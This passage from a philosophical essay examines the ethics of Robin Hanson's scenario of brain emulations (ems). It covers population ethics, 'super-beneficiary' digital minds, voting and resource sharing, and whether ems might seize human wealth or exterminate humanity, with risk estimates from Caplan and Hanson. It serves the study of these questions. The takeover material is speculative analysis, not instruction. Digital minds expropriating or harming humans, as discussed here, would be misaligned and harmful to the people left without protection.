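Someone who holds the average view can reject step 2, because the newcomers lower the average. But the average view has the worse implication that adding tortured ems can be better than adding a larger number of ems with good lives. Adding 100 million ems at 8 to the original population lowers its average from 10 to 9, while adding one million tortured ems at −10 lowers it only to about 9.8.

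Critical-level views have the same problem. If c is 3, the 1,600 million ems at 2 have a value of −1,600 million, while a hundred million ems at −10 have a value of −1,300 million. A world of tortured ems would then be better than a much larger one in which every life is worth living. Lowering c makes this less likely but brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion.

Other philosophers suggest that each additional good life adds less value than the one before, so the total value of poor lives can't exceed some limit, however many there are. Parfit objects that we can't say the same about suffering, because the billionth tortured em matters as much as the first. He thinks it implausible to treat good lives differently from bad ones.

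Jan Narveson holds that we should make people happy but have no reason to create people just because they would be happy. This would remove the main argument for creating billions of ems. However, Greaves describes a problem with this view that John Broome raised. Suppose adding someone with a welfare of 5 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same person with a welfare of 100. Then the two additions must be equally good, which is absurd.

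Parfit's own solution relies on the idea that some comparisons are imprecise. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, even though the first life is clearly worse than the last. Similarly, in a series of worlds that runs from a small, flourishing population to a huge, drab one, each world might be no worse than the one before, but the last could still be worse than the first. This lets Parfit say that enough excellent lives are better than any number of poor ones. It also means giving up a single numerical scale for all lives, like the one in the table.

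Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, arguing that we find it repugnant only because we can't imagine such large numbers. Budolfson and Spears (2022) argue in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that formal proofs show nobody can avoid it without giving up some other attractive principle. Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues (2021) argue in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* that a theory need not avoid the conclusion to be acceptable.

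These disputes leave it unclear whether governments should limit copying to keep wages up. They matter much less for changes that improve ems' lives without reducing their number. If a better manager or an evening off raises each em's welfare from 2 to 3 without lowering output, the world is better on the total, average and critical-level views.

### Sharing with minds that need less

Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism would require everyone to be sacrificed to it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could be like this. They use the politer word "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

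Ems would have some of these advantages without any redesign, because they are fast and take few resources to run and copy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

Engineers might go further by altering minds or designing new ones. Our pleasures fade through boredom and tolerance, and they may also be weaker than our worst pains. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much, so natural selection would have favored pain more intense than pleasure. A designed mind could feel pleasure as intense as the worst pain. If satisfying desires is what matters, a mind could be designed with a single desire that is easy to satisfy, such as that a certain red button be pressed at least once.

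*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways of outweighing humans. One being might gain more than any human could, or many beings might gain more in total. Ordinary ems would mostly outweigh humans in the second way. That makes their claims harder to dismiss, because a billion ems that each want another year of life, unlike a single being with unlimited wants, want something humans also want, and giving it to them takes far fewer resources.

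This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat ems as equals. If a government divided a basic income equally among humans and a rapidly growing em population, each share would soon be too small to feed a human. If the government instead spent the money wherever it bought the most life, nearly all of it would go to ems. Ems would also have most of the votes, and could use them to change taxes and property law. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly. He considers speed-weighted votes feasible, but checking everyone's speed would require intrusive monitoring.

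Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what we would do if humans could multiply as ems can. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit births or require parents to set aside money for each child. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share one vote with their copies. Applying the same rules to ems would not treat them as lesser beings. But vote-sharing would give a clan of a billion members no more voting power than one human, which seems very unfair if its members have lived apart for years and want different things.

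They also propose a compromise over resources. On the total view, giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans would be almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans could still be very rich. If the economy doubled every month, it would be about a million times larger after 20 months, and 0.01% of it would be roughly 100 times today's entire output.

The agreement would be hard to keep once ems are in charge. Shulman and Bostrom consider designing most digital minds to support it. They argue that this need not resemble brainwashing, because a newly designed mind has no default values to override and might have no hidden wishes that conflict with its loyalty. Neither reason applies well to ems, because an em already has the values of the person who was scanned, and a loyalty that engineers added might conflict with many of them.

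### What would happen to biological humans?

Humans in Hanson's scenario can't earn wages, but they start out owning almost everything. Caplan therefore objected at Econlib to Hanson's description of them as marginalised. General Motors' majority shareholders aren't marginalised just because they don't assemble the cars. Hanson expects the human share of wealth to fall while the total rises quickly. If total wealth doubled every month for a year and the human share fell from 100% to 1%, humans would still end the year about 40 times richer.

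Keeping this wealth is another matter. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing it. Ems live through millennia in one human year, so he puts the risk at about 40% a year. This corresponds to 100 generations, each lasting ten subjective years for a kilo-em:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

With generations of 25 years, the risk falls to 18% a year. But 0.5% may be too low, since it implies one expropriation in 200 generations, and revolutions and conquests have dispossessed human elites much more often. However, the risks for different generations are probably linked. If humans survived the first fifty generations, that would be some evidence that em institutions were stable and that the next fifty would leave them alone too.

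Caplan adds in his summary at Econlib that ems would soon develop a separate identity. They would vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to production, and he thinks this could lead to genocide. He isn't worried, because he expects employers to choose docile ems. But then the qualities that would make ems' lives more like good human lives, such as independence and loyalty to their own kind, might also make ems more dangerous to humans.

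Hanson replied that he offered only "a reasonable hope" and no guarantees. Caplan reported at Econlib (2016) that Hanson had admitted in a debate to a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%. On his own scale, a 30% chance of losing 0.1 points is an expected loss of 0.03 points, a hundredth of what he thinks the world gains by reaching the em era.

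Hanson hopes that the shared laws and financial system that would protect retired ems would protect humans too. Workers today rarely kill pensioners and take their savings, partly because they share these institutions and partly because they know the pensioners. In a 2009 post at Overcoming Bias, he compared living alongside much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree should care more about whether the locals obey the law and respect her property than about whether they share her values.

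This protection works only if ems find it hard to rob humans without endangering each other. States have often taken property from one group while protecting everyone else's, and a law could easily single out people with biological bodies. Humans would be safer if they owned shares in the same companies and funds as ems, because their property would then be hard to separate. Hanson recommends mixing human and em institutions. In Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2*, he also suggests that older generations could pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties, though such contracts depend on courts that the younger generation would run.

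Humans who own nothing would be in danger even if ems never broke a law. In another post at Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, and might starve without charity or insurance. He proposes splitting a broad bundle of shares, bonds and property into two assets. One pays out if automation suddenly takes most jobs by a certain date, for example if the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. The other pays out if it doesn't. Workers would buy the first and investors the second. The seller takes no risk, because exactly one of the assets will pay out.

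Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year. At fair odds, the policy would pay out roughly one year's wages. That payout could grow into a fortune in an economy that doubled every month, but after a slower kind of automation it would soon run out. Someone who lives on a few dollars a day couldn't afford the insurance at all. Feeding such people would take a tiny fraction of an em economy's output, but help would have to reach them within weeks, and if it didn't come, they couldn't strike for it because they would have no jobs.

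### By whose values?

Hanson expects many readers to dislike the em world, partly because of the era they live in. In his account, farming societies needed strong social pressure to make former foragers work hard and obey. Wealth has since relaxed that pressure, so people in rich countries have drifted back towards forager values such as leisure, travel and sharing. Poor ems would instead place more value on work, order, hierarchy and religion, and might judge our lives much as a strict farmer would.

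If values change mainly because circumstances do, we can't assume that our values are the result of moral progress, but we can't assume that ems' values would be either. A forager might have objected that farmers would work longer for duller food, and the fact that farmers would learn to admire hard work wouldn't have answered the objection.

Caplan rejects the comparison. He finds Shakespeare's characters at least as believable as those in modern fiction, and takes this as evidence that human nature has hardly changed. He also denies that ems would be our descendants, because he thinks almost everyone uses that word only for biological humans. These two objections are in tension, because if human nature is so constant, we should easily recognise a faithful copy of a human as one of us.

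Still, Caplan has a point about descent. Hanson compares readers who reject the em world to parents who disown their children. But he expects nearly all ems to come from about a thousand scanned people, so almost everyone else's descendants would be the humans living on investments or charity, not ems. This weakens the appeal to parental feeling, though it doesn't make ems' welfare matter less.

Scott Alexander, at Slate Star Codex, criticises people who approve in advance of whatever values the future has. He thinks they usually imagine values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science-fiction story about a society that had legalised rape and regarded objections as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for even imagining it. Alexander credits Hanson with describing a future that will upset even people who claim to be relaxed about changing values, but he sees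 no duty to welcome that future. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander puts too much weight on leisure, when many of the people we most admire are devoted to their work.

They could both be right, because some changes are more serious than others. In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a woman tells Hanson that she wouldn't mind coming to like different foods, but would mind losing the wish to eat food she enjoys. Similarly, an em that prefers work to travel has changed less seriously than one that no longer cares whether anybody is happy.

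Ems' opinions deserve a lot of weight in judging whether their lives are good for them. Those opinions are much less useful in deciding which ems to create, because employers would select ems that approved of the em world, and a quite different population would probably approve of itself too. The people deciding which ems to create can only use their own values, informed by what early ems tell them.

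Acting on those values could also be dangerous. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson uses "value totalitarianism" to describe attempts to ensure that every future mind has approved values. He notes that parents teach their values to children, but that we are revolted by children so indoctrinated that they can no longer question what they learned. Preventing anyone from creating minds with the wrong values would also require a worldwide authority. A rule against creating ems that would suffer would require much less control over what ems believe, although someone would still have to enforce it.
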